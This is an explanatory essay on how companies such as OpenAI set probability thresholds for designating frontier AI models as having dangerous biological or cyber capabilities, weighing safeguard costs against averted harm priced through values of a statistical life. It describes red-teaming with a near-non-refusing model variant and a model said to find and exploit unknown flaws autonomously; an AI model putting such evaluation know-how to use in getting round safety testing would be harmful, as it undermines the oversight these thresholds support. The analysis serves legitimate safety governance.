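# Putting mass-casualty harms in money to set thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

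## How the cost of missing a dangerous capability sets a threshold

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them test new models for abilities that could help someone kill many people or do very large economic damage. The main examples are help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. A test seldom settles whether a model has such an ability, so a company may release a dangerous model without protection or hold back a harmless one. How sure it should be that a model is dangerous before acting depends on what each mistake costs. Comparing those costs requires expressing deaths, economic damage and lost benefits in one unit, which in practice is money. The comparison counts only harm to people now alive.

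### What a test shows and what designation triggers

In a dangerous capability test, the model attempts tasks that stand in for steps of an attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models that might enable severe harm, describes one such procedure. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides the route to an attack into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It tests whether the model can supply critical information at each stage, including help when laboratory work goes wrong. The testers use a variant of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software they have, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it.

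OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each one, it sets a test cut-off in advance, which is a score suggesting that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. If the company needs more evidence, it uses laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which specialists try to elicit the dangerous behaviour. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, so the outcome is a judgement. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

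Designating a model means treating it as having a dangerous capability, which OpenAI does at two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model is Critical if, for instance, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. This level also requires safeguards during development, and under the 2025 policy OpenAI halts further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to receive that designation. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, given the right tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them,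 with no human directing the individual steps.

Safeguards add computing overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. They also delay and restrict users' access. The safeguard cost, S, includes these and all other losses from designating a model. The averted harm, H, is the expected loss that safeguards would prevent if the model has the capability. A false negative, or missed capability, means failing to designate a model that has the capability, and a false positive, or needless designation, means designating a model that lacks it.

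### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, given all the evidence, including the tests. The costs are as follows.

| | Model has the capability | Model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Designate | S | S |
| Do not designate | H | 0 |

Harm that the safeguards could not stop happens under either choice, so it drops out. Designation costs S whatever the truth turns out to be. Inaction costs H with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages p × H. Designation is therefore the cheaper choice when

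p × H > S

and the break-even probability, the designation threshold, is

p* = S / H.

The same rule often appears in terms of the costs of errors, and there the bookkeeping needs some care. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives the expected cost of acting as (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive, and the expected cost of holding back as p times the cost of a false negative. Both error costs come from subtracting each action's payoff from the best payoff available in that state. If the model lacks the capability, the best outcome costs nothing, so a needless designation costs S. If the model has the capability, even the best outcome costs S, because somebody still has to pay for the safeguards. Missing the capability is then worse than the best outcome by H − S. The cost ratio is

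R = (H − S) / S = H / S − 1.

Setting the two expected error costs equal, (1 − p) × S = p × (H − S), gives S = p × H again, and since 1 + R equals H / S,

p* = S / H = 1 / (1 + R).

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donor kidneys, reaches the same formula, 1 / (1 + β), where β is the cost of a false negative when a false positive costs 1. Using H / S as β, without first subtracting S from H, gives a threshold that is too low. The error hardly matters when H is much larger than S, but when H is only twice S, it gives a threshold of 33% instead of 50%.

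Suppose, with invented figures, that designating a model costs $2 billion and that the safeguards would avert $100 billion of expected loss if the model has the capability. Then R = 98 / 2 = 49, and the break-even probability p* is 2%. At a probability of 5%, inaction carries an expected loss of $5 billion, so the safeguards are worth their cost. At 1%, the expected loss is $1 billion and they are not. Now take a hundred models, each with exactly a 2% chance of having the capability. Designating them all costs $200 billion. Designating none also costs $200 billion on average, because an average of two models have the capability. R is the number of needless designations for each correct one at break-even, so nearly all of a company's designations can turn out to be needless even when it follows the rule correctly.

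The derivation assumes that the decision-maker minimises expected cost and gives disasters no weight beyond their size, and that S is the same whether or not the capability is there. If H is smaller than S, the threshold exceeds 1 and designation never lowers expected cost.

The 2% threshold applies to the probability after testing, and a clean test, one that finds no harmful output, can lower that probability only slightly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, compares a model that produces harmful output on 1 in 1,000 prompts with a model that does so on 1 in 2,000. If 520 prompts all come back clean, the odds that the model is the more dangerous one fall only to 0.77 times what they were. If the higher rate counts as having the capability and the probability before testing is 5%, the clean result lowers it to 3.9%, which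 is still above the threshold. Reaching 2% would take about 1,900 clean prompts. Kaur finds that clean results generally provide weaker evidence the rarer the harmful output is, unless the testers find a procedure that separates dangerous models from safe ones more sharply.

### What goes into the averted harm

Nobody observes H directly. In its simplest form it is a product of four factors:

H = (rise in the yearly probability of attack) × (loss per attack) × (share of the loss that safeguards avert) × (years of exposure).

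The $100 billion in the example is the product of a rise of 1 percentage point a year, a loss of $5 trillion, safeguards that avert half of that loss, and four years of exposure. These figures are also invented. Estimating the real ones requires a different kind of evidence for each factor.

| Factor | Invented value | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the yearly probability of attack | 1 percentage point | Expert forecasts; experiments on uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI system |
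| Loss per attack | $5 trillion | Historical and incident records; economic models; the value of a statistical life, which converts deaths into money |
| Share of the loss that safeguards avert | 50% | Attempts to break the safeguards; judgement about what attackers could get elsewhere |
| Years of exposure | 4 | Forecasts of when comparable models become available without safeguards, or when defences catch up |

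Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any one of them becomes a tenfold error in H and in p*. Multiplying their averages is also accurate only if the factors are unrelated. If AI mostly helps novices, and novices mostly attempt small attacks, then the probability rises mostly for attacks that cause smaller losses, and estimating the rise in probability separately from the loss per attack will overstate H.

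All four factors assume the model has the capability, and p accounts for the uncertainty about whether it does. An analyst who lowers the estimated rise in attacks because the tests were ambiguous, and then multiplies by p, counts the same uncertainty twice.

The rise in probability has to be absolute. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, illustrate why: 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. They also point out that the baseline is unclear, since it could be the world without AI or the world with every competitor's current models in it. If companies include their competitors' expected future models in the baseline, each can use the recklessness it expects from the others to justify its own. OpenAI allows itself a version of this adjustment. It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a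 comparable model without comparable safeguards, provided, among other conditions, that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise and that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. In the formula, such a release reduces the share of the loss that OpenAI's safeguards can avert, so H falls and the threshold rises even though the world has become more dangerous.

The length of the period also matters. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would suit the business year but could miss biological weapons, which may take several years to develop.

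Developers' definitions of severe harm are a poor guide to the loss per attack because they set minimums. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs into hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how it meets new legal requirements, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. Using $200 billion instead of $5 trillion in the example lowers H to $4 billion and raises the threshold from 2% to 50%. Using $1 billion lowers H to $20 million, far too little to justify a $2 billion safeguard. Smaller attacks would presumably be more frequent, but the model would have to add at least one a year for the safeguard to be worth its price. The case for a low threshold therefore depends on losses far above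 these minimums.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer considers extra safety measures necessary. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the simple example of a system that succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that spreads through a network and causes damage, such as wiping a server. It recommends agreeing on the threshold while designing the test, before there are results to argue over. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of the harm. American aviation rules, for example, cap the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight at one in a billion per flight-hour.

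The designation threshold p* is how probable it must be that a model has crossed the capability threshold before designating it is worthwhile. If a developer lowers the capability threshold, it will catch weaker models, which add less to the risk, so H is smaller and p* is higher.

Koessler and colleagues made the early case for using risk thresholds in AI. Capabilities are only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to do harm and how prepared society is. In 2024, companies seemed to focus more on whether a capability could lead to catastrophe than on how likely that was, which can make capability thresholds too strict. Risk thresholds also put biological and cyber risks into common units, so that a developer does not spend heavily on the smaller one. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is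 acceptable.

One objection is that the estimates are unreliable, because there is little incident data, experts have to fill the gap with judgement, and companies would have a reason to produce low numbers. The three authors therefore recommend defining a risk threshold, modelling how capabilities lead to harm, using that model to help choose a capability threshold, and relying mainly on the capability threshold for decisions. The four-factor product for H is a crude model of this kind. Unreliable estimates are a good reason to distrust any single value of H, but not to leave the estimate out. A company that picks a capability threshold without one is still deciding how much risk is acceptable, but nobody can check that decision.

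### Who chooses the balance, and what has changed since 2024

Koessler and colleagues treat the expected ratio of false negatives to false positives as a normative choice, along with how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of mitigation should count. A more cautious choice means a lower threshold and more false positives. Existing regulation elsewhere gives little guidance on how low to set the threshold, because the yearly probability that regulators accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

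Their ratio is based on the number of errors and R on what those errors cost, and the formula connects the two. Once H and S are fixed, so is the balance between the errors. But setting H and S still requires value judgements about what price to put on a death and whose lost benefits count. Anyone who wants a margin of safety beyond expected cost has to add it openly. Koessler and colleagues would rather have regulators than companies make these choices, since most of the people at risk are outside the company.

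In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI reports that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is close to what the three authors had asked for. Its risk tiers, however, are still descriptions of what a model can do. The document is OpenAI's account of its own protocols under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it puts no number on the "appropriate safety margins" it uses. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, and they too wrote of limits on how capable AI becomes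 relative to people.

OpenAI has acted as if false negatives are worse than false positives, without stating by how much. It has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even with no direct evidence. Astra was one such model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached that level. "Cannot rule out" is compatible with a probability of 10% or of 2%, and the formula gives a different cost ratio for each. A company that designates a model at 10% acts as if a missed capability cost at least 9 times as much as a needless designation, while at 2% the ratio is at least 49.

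## Wage studies and official values of a statistical life

Analysts usually price the deaths in an attack using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives an example in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $100 × 100,000 = $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million.

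The VSL is a price for small changes in the risk of death, such as those from EPA regulations, which typically lower a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. The $10 million figure does not mean that anyone in the group has agreed to die for that amount, and it does not show what anyone would pay to rescue a particular person. The EPA once proposed the name "value of mortality risk reduction", with prices per one-in-a-million risk, because the usual name sounds like a price on a person. In those units, the $10 million in the example becomes $10.

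A mass-casualty attack can also be a small risk to each person. At $10 million a death, the hypothetical $5 trillion loss per attack used earlier equals 500,000 deaths. A rise of 1 percentage point in the yearly probability of that attack adds 5,000 expected deaths a year. Spread over the roughly 340 million people in the United States, that is an extra risk of about 1 in 70,000 per person, close to the one in the EPA's example. Wage data cannot show whether people would pay more to reduce the same risk if the deaths would come all at once.

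### How wage studies produce the number

Most of the estimates behind the EPA's value come from pay. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more. For every 10,000 workers who take the riskier job, employers pay an extra $10 million and one more worker is expected to die. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists collect data on large numbers of workers and fit an equation such as

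annual pay = a + b × (yearly risk of death at work) + c × (other traits of the worker and the job).

The coefficient b measures how pay changes with risk when the other traits stay the same, so b is the VSL. An extra $1,000 for an extra risk of 0.0001 gives b = $10 million. If a study uses the logarithm of pay, the coefficient gives a percentage, which the analyst must convert to dollars. For example, if pay rises by 0.2% for each extra death per 100,000 workers and average pay is $60,000, the premium is $120 and the VSL is $12 million.

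The estimate depends on which other job and worker traits the equation includes. Dangerous jobs are often noisy or dirty, and many cause nonfatal injuries. If $400 of the $1,000 premium compensates for those things and the equation omits them, the estimate will be $10 million instead of the correct $6 million. Omitting skill can lower the estimate, because skilled workers can command higher pay and may give up some of that pay for safer work. This makes safe jobs look well paid and can even make b negative.

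Workers also choose their jobs, and those who mind danger least will accept dangerous work for the smallest premium. Wage data therefore tend to understate what the average person would want for taking the same risk. This matters for attacks because the victims would include people who would never have taken a dangerous job for that premium.

The equation also uses recorded death rates, while workers respond to the risk they think they face. Suppose a worker demands $1,000 for what she believes is an extra risk of 1 in 20,000, when it is really 1 in 10,000. Her price is $20 million per expected death, but the equation gives $10 million. The recorded rates can be crude, too. If a study assigns everyone in an industry the same average risk, a mining company's accountant is assigned the same risk as its miners. Random errors of this kind push b towards zero. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates*,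 an appendix to the agency's guidelines for economic analysis, notes that its wage studies may contain considerable measurement error.

Publication bias would inflate the published average. Economists expect dangerous jobs to pay more, so a researcher who finds the reverse may blame the data and never publish. Suppose the true VSL is $5 million and each study's estimate has a standard error (its typical random error) of $5 million. If journals publish only positive estimates, the published average is $6.4 million. If they publish only estimates that are positive and statistically significant, it is about $12.5 million. All 26 estimates on the EPA's list are positive, which is the pattern selective publication would produce, but higher pay for dangerous work would produce it too.

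These biases shift the estimates in different directions and may not cancel out. The estimates on the EPA's list date from 1974 to 1991 and range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars. Dillingham (1985) has two estimates on the list, $2.0 million and $8.7 million. Kniesner and Leeth (1991) report $1.3 million for the United States, $7.4 million for Australia and $17.0 million for Japan, a thirteenfold range that differences in income cannot explain.

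Combining many studies reduces random error, but reviewers still have to decide which studies to include and how to weight them. Between 2004 and 2008, the EPA's air office used a range of $1 million to $10 million per statistical life, taken from two reviews of the wage literature. The low end was the 25th percentile of the estimates in a review of 33 studies, and the high end was the 75th percentile in a review of 43.

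### Asking people instead

Surveys describe a risk and ask people what they would pay to reduce it. They can include people without jobs and ask about a disease, which wage data cannot price. Their main weakness is that respondents do not have to pay. Many people also find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, but only $150 to remove a risk twice as large, has a VSL of $10 million by the first answer and $7.5 million by the second.

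The five survey estimates on the EPA's list range from $2.7 million to $8.5 million and average $6.2 million, while the 21 wage estimates average $11.7 million. Using only the surveys would lower the EPA's value by about 40%, though five surveys are too few to show that surveys generally give lower values than wage studies.

### What US agencies use

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) keeps a method from 2013 and updates the result for prices and real incomes. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives low, central and high values for the Department of Health and Human Services. The Environmental Protection Agency fits a curve to its 26 estimates and uses the curve's mean.

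| Agency | VSL | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | Base year 2025 |
| HHS, low | $6.6 million | Risks in 2026, in 2025 dollars |
| HHS, central | $14.1 million | Risks in 2026, in 2025 dollars |
| HHS, high | $21.5 million | Risks in 2026, in 2025 dollars |
| EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 dollars |

Adjusting for inflation since 2022 would bring the EPA's figure to nearly $12 million. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because HHS and the Department of Transportation raise their values as real earnings grow, while the EPA has updated its central estimate only for prices and handles income growth separately. The agencies also rely on different studies. HHS uses a 2016 review by Robinson and Hammitt, which arrived at a range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars. Price and earnings growth have since raised those values by about 55%.

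The close match between the HHS and Department of Transportation values is weak evidence that either is right, because both started from about $9 million in 2012 or 2013 and then made similar adjustments. That starting point can also change quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives the Department of Transportation's value as $6.0 million in 2009 and $9.1 million for 2012. That is an increase of half in three years, far more than inflation.

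### Whether age should matter

The three agencies normally apply one value to victims of every age. In 2003, the EPA varied the value by age in a sensitivity analysis, a test of how far a result depends on an assumption. For a proposed air-pollution programme, it valued the lives of older people at $2.3 million and those of younger people at $3.7 million. This lowered the estimated yearly benefits by more than $13 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Critics called the adjustment a "senior death discount". The EPA abandoned it, and Congress then barred funding for analyses that adjusted the VSL for age.

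Research has not settled how the value of a statistical life changes with age. Some wage studies find that it peaks in middle age, while others find that it rises with age or does not change significantly. Older people have fewer years to lose, but they may also have more savings to spend on safety.

A value per life-year accounts for age without a separate VSL for each group. HHS derives it from its central VSL of $14.1 million and the 40.7 years that a 40-year-old can expect to live. Discounting at 3% a year, which gives later years less weight, reduces these to 23.1 years, so each is worth $14.1 million / 23.1 = $611,000. The death of someone with 12 years left then costs about $6.1 million, and the death of a child with 70 years left costs about $17.8 million. Compared with applying the central VSL to every death, this method more than halves the loss from a pathogen that kills mainly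 old people, but adds only about a quarter to the loss from one that kills mainly children. It assumes that every discounted year has the same value, and the EPA recommends against it because some studies contradict such assumptions.

In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products, issued guidance that doubled the VSL for people under 18 to $26 million in sensitivity analyses. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission argued that a handful of surveys, some of them covering parents in Milan and Orlando, could not support the doubling, and that some of the differences between adults and children were not statistically significant. It also objected that the value assigned to a person would halve on their eighteenth birthday, and that courts might strike down rules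 that relied on the method. Lisa Robinson, a co-author of the research behind the doubling, had warned that the size of any difference was uncertain.

The withdrawal shows that the evidence for a factor of two is thin, but parents may still value their children's safety more than their own. The factor would have a modest effect on a mass-casualty estimate. If a fifth of the victims were children, doubling the value assigned to their lives would raise the total by a fifth.

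### Deaths in poorer countries

National income matters much more than age. People with less money can pay less for safety, even if they value their lives just as highly. Analysts who carry a US value to another country often use the formula

VSL abroad = US VSL × (income abroad / US income)^e,

where e, the income elasticity, says how strongly the VSL responds to income. With e = 0, every country gets the US value. With e = 1, a country with a quarter of US income gets a quarter of the US value. HHS assumes that e = 1 when it projects US values forward, while the EPA has used 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0. Those elasticities describe income growth over time in one country, and applying them between countries is a further assumption. OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* takes a more direct route, with separate estimates for the United States, the European Union, high-income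 countries, and low- and middle-income countries.

Suppose that an attack kills 1 million people worldwide, 4% of them in the United States, and that average income elsewhere is a quarter of the US level. HHS's central VSL then gives the following totals.

| Treatment of deaths abroad | Average value per death | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| US value for everyone | $14.1 million | $14.1 trillion |
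| Income adjustment, e = 0.4 | $8.3 million | $8.3 trillion |
| Income adjustment, e = 1 | $3.9 million | $3.9 trillion |
| No value | $0.6 million | $0.6 trillion |

The last row leaves out 96% of the victims, so it should not be used in a comparison meant to cover everyone now alive. Choosing between the other rows is harder. Adjusting for income makes most sense when the people at risk would pay for their own protection, because a high imported value could force them to give up food or medicine for a risk reduction they would not have bought. But the cost of safeguards on an AI model falls largely on the developer and its users, so a poor person's inability to pay is a weak reason to assign her death a lower value. The case for equal values is therefore stronger for AI safeguards than for a poor country's own road-safety budget.

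An analyst has to use the same value of a statistical life on both sides of the comparison. If delaying a model also delays medical advances that would save lives, the deaths caused by the delay belong in S, at the same value as deaths from an attack in H. An analyst who uses the US value for attack victims abroad, but values the benefits people there lose by what they could afford to pay, will make designation look better than it is.

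### When the EPA stopped using dollar values for clean air

In January 2026, the EPA stopped assigning dollar values to the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). It explained why in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), for a rule on emissions from combustion turbines. The agency argues that its past estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", that the health effects have become more uncertain as pollution has fallen, and that a national average benefit per ton ignores differences in weather, atmospheric chemistry and the number of people nearby. It lists the dollar value of a death among the uncertainties, but its argument is mainly about how many deaths pollution causes. The EPA will continue to report emissions and plans to return to dollar values once it trusts the modelling.

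The same analysis still estimates the rule's effect on industry in dollars, as a net saving of $34 million to $87 million over eight years at a 3% discount rate. According to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, the agency's 2024 proposal for tighter standards included an estimate of up to $670 million in health benefits.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the EPA had for decades published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside its central estimates, with the support of outside reviewers. Hubbell formerly led the EPA team that developed the agency's software for these estimates. They point out that compliance costs are uncertain too, yet the agency kept those in dollars and wrote only a few lines about their uncertainty. They also cite a 2025 OECD review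 of 277 studies from 49 countries as evidence that the VSL has been heavily studied. Many studies can still share the same bias, so the size of the literature does not resolve the objections to wage data.

An EPA spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that not monetizing a health effect is different from not valuing it. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, argued in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that health effects without a dollar figure are easier to ignore when industry's costs have one. The legal effect may be smaller than the reaction suggests. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that under the Clean Air Act, the agency sets standards without weighing industry's costs against monetized health benefits.

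A range would address the EPA's fair complaint that a single figure can hide a great deal of uncertainty. Stating the cost in dollars but leaving the benefit blank in practice treats the benefit as zero. The same could happen with AI models, because a company can price computing overhead and delayed sales far more easily than an attack that has never happened. The EPA's decision also left the VSL in place. The agency's explanatory page, updated on 26 January 2026, still recommends its central value for analyses that quantify reductions in mortality risk.

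### The range that remains

For deaths in the United States, HHS's low and high values are a reasonable range, and the other two agencies' figures fall inside it. The high value is 3.3 times the low one. For the worldwide attack above, the low value with a full income adjustment averages about $1.8 million per death, while the high value applied equally to everyone is $21.5 million, nearly twelve times as much. When deaths are the only harm in H, the designation threshold changes by the same factor. More wage studies might narrow the factor of 3.3, but the remaining factor of about 3.6 comes from deciding whether a death should count for less where people are poorer.

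## Surveys and theory on valuing many deaths at once

Multiplying the number of deaths by the VSL gives 10,000 deaths in one attack the same monetary value as 10,000 deaths in separate accidents. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), a review of theory and surveys, confirms that standard cost-benefit analysis works this way, with no catastrophe premium (extra weight for deaths that occur in one event). The multiplication could give the wrong value for three reasons. An attack may be so large that each person's risk is no longer small, people may mind deaths more when they occur together, and they may dread a deliberate attack more than an accident at work.

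### When each person's risk is large

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the VSL to a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. At $10 million per life, avoiding that chance is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per head of about $85,000. The payment protects the rest of a person's life, so lifetime consumption is a better test of whether it is affordable. Jones puts average consumption at about $56,000 a year. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will consume about $2.2 million, and $100,000 is about 4.5% of that.

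For a 50% risk, the same multiplication gives $5 million, more than twice everything the person will ever consume. Jones's utility function, in which the benefit of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, gives a rough idea of where the multiplication starts to fail. Set current consumption at 1 and let a year of life with consumption c be worth 5.5 − 1/c, which matches a VSL of $10 million. A person who gives up a share m of consumption for life to remove an immediate risk of death p then breaks even when

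5.5 − 1 / (1 − m) = (1 − p) × 4.5, so m = 4.5p / (1 + 4.5p).

The table converts this into a price per expected death. It also gives the smallest payment the same person would accept to bear the risk.

| Risk of death | Most a person would pay to remove it, per expected death | Least a person would accept to bear it, per expected death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.0 million | $10.1 million |
| 1% | $9.6 million | $10.6 million |
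| 10% | $6.9 million | $22.2 million |
| 50% | $3.1 million | No amount is enough |

The two columns give similar prices up to a risk of about 1%. At 10%, the prices differ by a factor of three, and above about 18% no payment would compensate the person. There is a good case for using the compensation column when someone else imposes the risk, as an attacker does.

An attack far larger than the earlier $5 trillion example can still leave each person's risk small. If a model adds 1 percentage point to the yearly probability of an attack that would kill a tenth of humanity, each person's yearly risk of death rises by 0.1 percentage points, and multiplying by the VSL is still accurate. Multiplying would be inaccurate only if a model made the death of a large share of the population fairly likely.

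Several small catastrophic risks can still add up to a large one. Martin and Pindyck warn in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* that evaluating such events one at a time can lead to policies far from the best. If removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to the 40-year-old, paying that much to remove each of ten separate risks would take nearly half of their remaining consumption.

### Testing Jones's estimate and Chevalier's objection

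Jones then estimates how much a country should spend on reducing the risk. His main case places no value on future generations and assumes a 1% risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. A simplified formula puts the best level of spending at 40% of output a year. His full model gives 15.8%, because it accounts for diminishing returns to spending and for people valuing their remaining consumption more as they give some up.

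Jones's 15.8% is inconsistent with his own value of life. Over ten years it comes to about 1.6 years of output, or $134,000 per person, while removing all the removable risk is worth only 0.5% × $10 million = $50,000 per person. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the January 2025 draft, which Jones labelled preliminary. His equation counts ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If both calculations use ten years, even the first dollars spent, which reduce risk the most, each buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The best level of spending in the main case is then zero, and the risk would have to be about 2.5 times as high before any spending was worthwhile.

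This error affects the spending estimate but not the $100,000. The estimate also depends on his assumption that safety spending works poorly. The safeguards on a single AI model might avert far more harm per dollar, so his spending figures are weak evidence about whether designation is worthwhile.

Jones also compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of output facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If that sacrifice prevented as many deaths as occurred, it cost roughly $3,400 per person / 0.003 = $1.1 million per death prevented, about a ninth of the $10 million VSL he uses. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount, but the pandemic is still weak support for that VSL.

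In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should spend significantly on AI risk but objects that both of Jones's benchmarks, the pandemic and the usual applications of the value of a statistical life (VSL), differ from it. Neither involves extinction, so Jones has to assume that the loss of everyone equals the sum of the individual losses. A country that pays for vaccines can also give them to its own citizens first, while one that prevents a global catastrophe also protects countries that paid nothing.

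She suggests asteroid defence as a closer comparison. She generously estimates that the United States spent $3 billion and halved the risk, lowering the probability of losing its population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, that is about 4,100 expected deaths averted, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's comparable figure, after allowing for the ten years that people will already have lived, is $7.5 million.

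Her estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. She assumes that an asteroid big enough to destroy a city would kill every American if it hit the United States. If such a strike killed 1 million people instead, the implied value of a life would rise to $1.2 million. NASA's 2022 test deflected an asteroid of that size. If the programme protects only against asteroids of that size, it averts about five expected deaths, at $600 million each. Asteroid spending therefore cannot show that, in a global catastrophe, Americans value their lives at a tenth of the official figure.

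Chevalier's point about shared benefits is stronger, but it concerns who will pay for protection, not the cost of a death. A government that counts only its own citizens will spend too little on protection that benefits the whole world. Her point about extinction is also weaker here, because the added harm of extinction, beyond the individual deaths, is mostly the loss of future generations, which this comparison leaves out.

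### When the deaths come together

Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same average. They quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's example of three problems. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. Each causes 200 expected deaths, so at $10 million per life, removing any of them is worth $2 billion. Sunstein would prioritize the first, because losing two-thirds of Americans would cost more than a million times as much as losing 200.

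He is probably right about the total cost, since hospitals, courts and food supplies might all fail. But an analyst can directly estimate the further deaths and economic losses from those failures, so adding a premium to each death for the same failures would count that harm twice. A separate premium is justified only if the deaths themselves are worse because they happen together.

Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that avoiding catastrophes conflicts with spreading risk fairly. Suppose two people face independent risks of death, and a government can either give one a 20% risk and the other none, or give each a 10% risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way, but the equal split, which is fairer, creates a 1% chance that both people die.

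| Risks of the two people | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% and 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Sharing the risk equally makes a single death less likely, but makes zero deaths and two deaths each 1 percentage point more likely. Someone who judges only by the number of deaths and prefers to share the risk must therefore prefer an even chance of zero or two deaths to one certain death. Catastrophe aversion means preferring the one certain death, so this person cannot consistently be catastrophe-averse too.

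Keeney's result has limited relevance to an attack because it assumes that one person's death does not make another's more likely. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends the result to linked risks and finds the conditions under which more equal and more closely linked risks make a situation more catastrophic. A safeguard that makes an attack less likely may lower everyone's risk, with no conflict between avoiding catastrophes and spreading risk equally. Keeney's result still matters for the premium because it shows that catastrophe aversion is open to dispute and has drawbacks.

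Concern about unequal outcomes can even be a reason to prefer the larger disaster. If a coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die, they share the same fate. If it decides which one of them dies, the expected number of deaths is the same, but one always dies while the other lives. Rheinberger and Treich show that these two cases are equally bad when welfare is the sum of everyone's utility, the usual approach in economics. Welfare functions that penalise unequal outcomes can rank the shared fate as better. Theory alone therefore does not determine whether the premium should be positive, negative or zero.

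### Putting a premium into the calculation

A simple way to include a premium is to multiply the value of a statistical life by N^a, where N is the number of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich trace this formula to Bohnenblust and Slovic (1998). There is no premium when a = 1. When a = 1.2, an event with 10,000 deaths counts as about 63,000 deaths, or 6.3 times as many. An exponent below 1 gives a discount. Rheinberger estimated an exponent of 0.84 from a 2010 survey about road deaths.

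| Deaths in one event | Multiplier with a = 0.84 | Multiplier with a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 6.3 |
| 1 million | 0.11 | 15.8 |
| 100 million | 0.05 | 39.8 |

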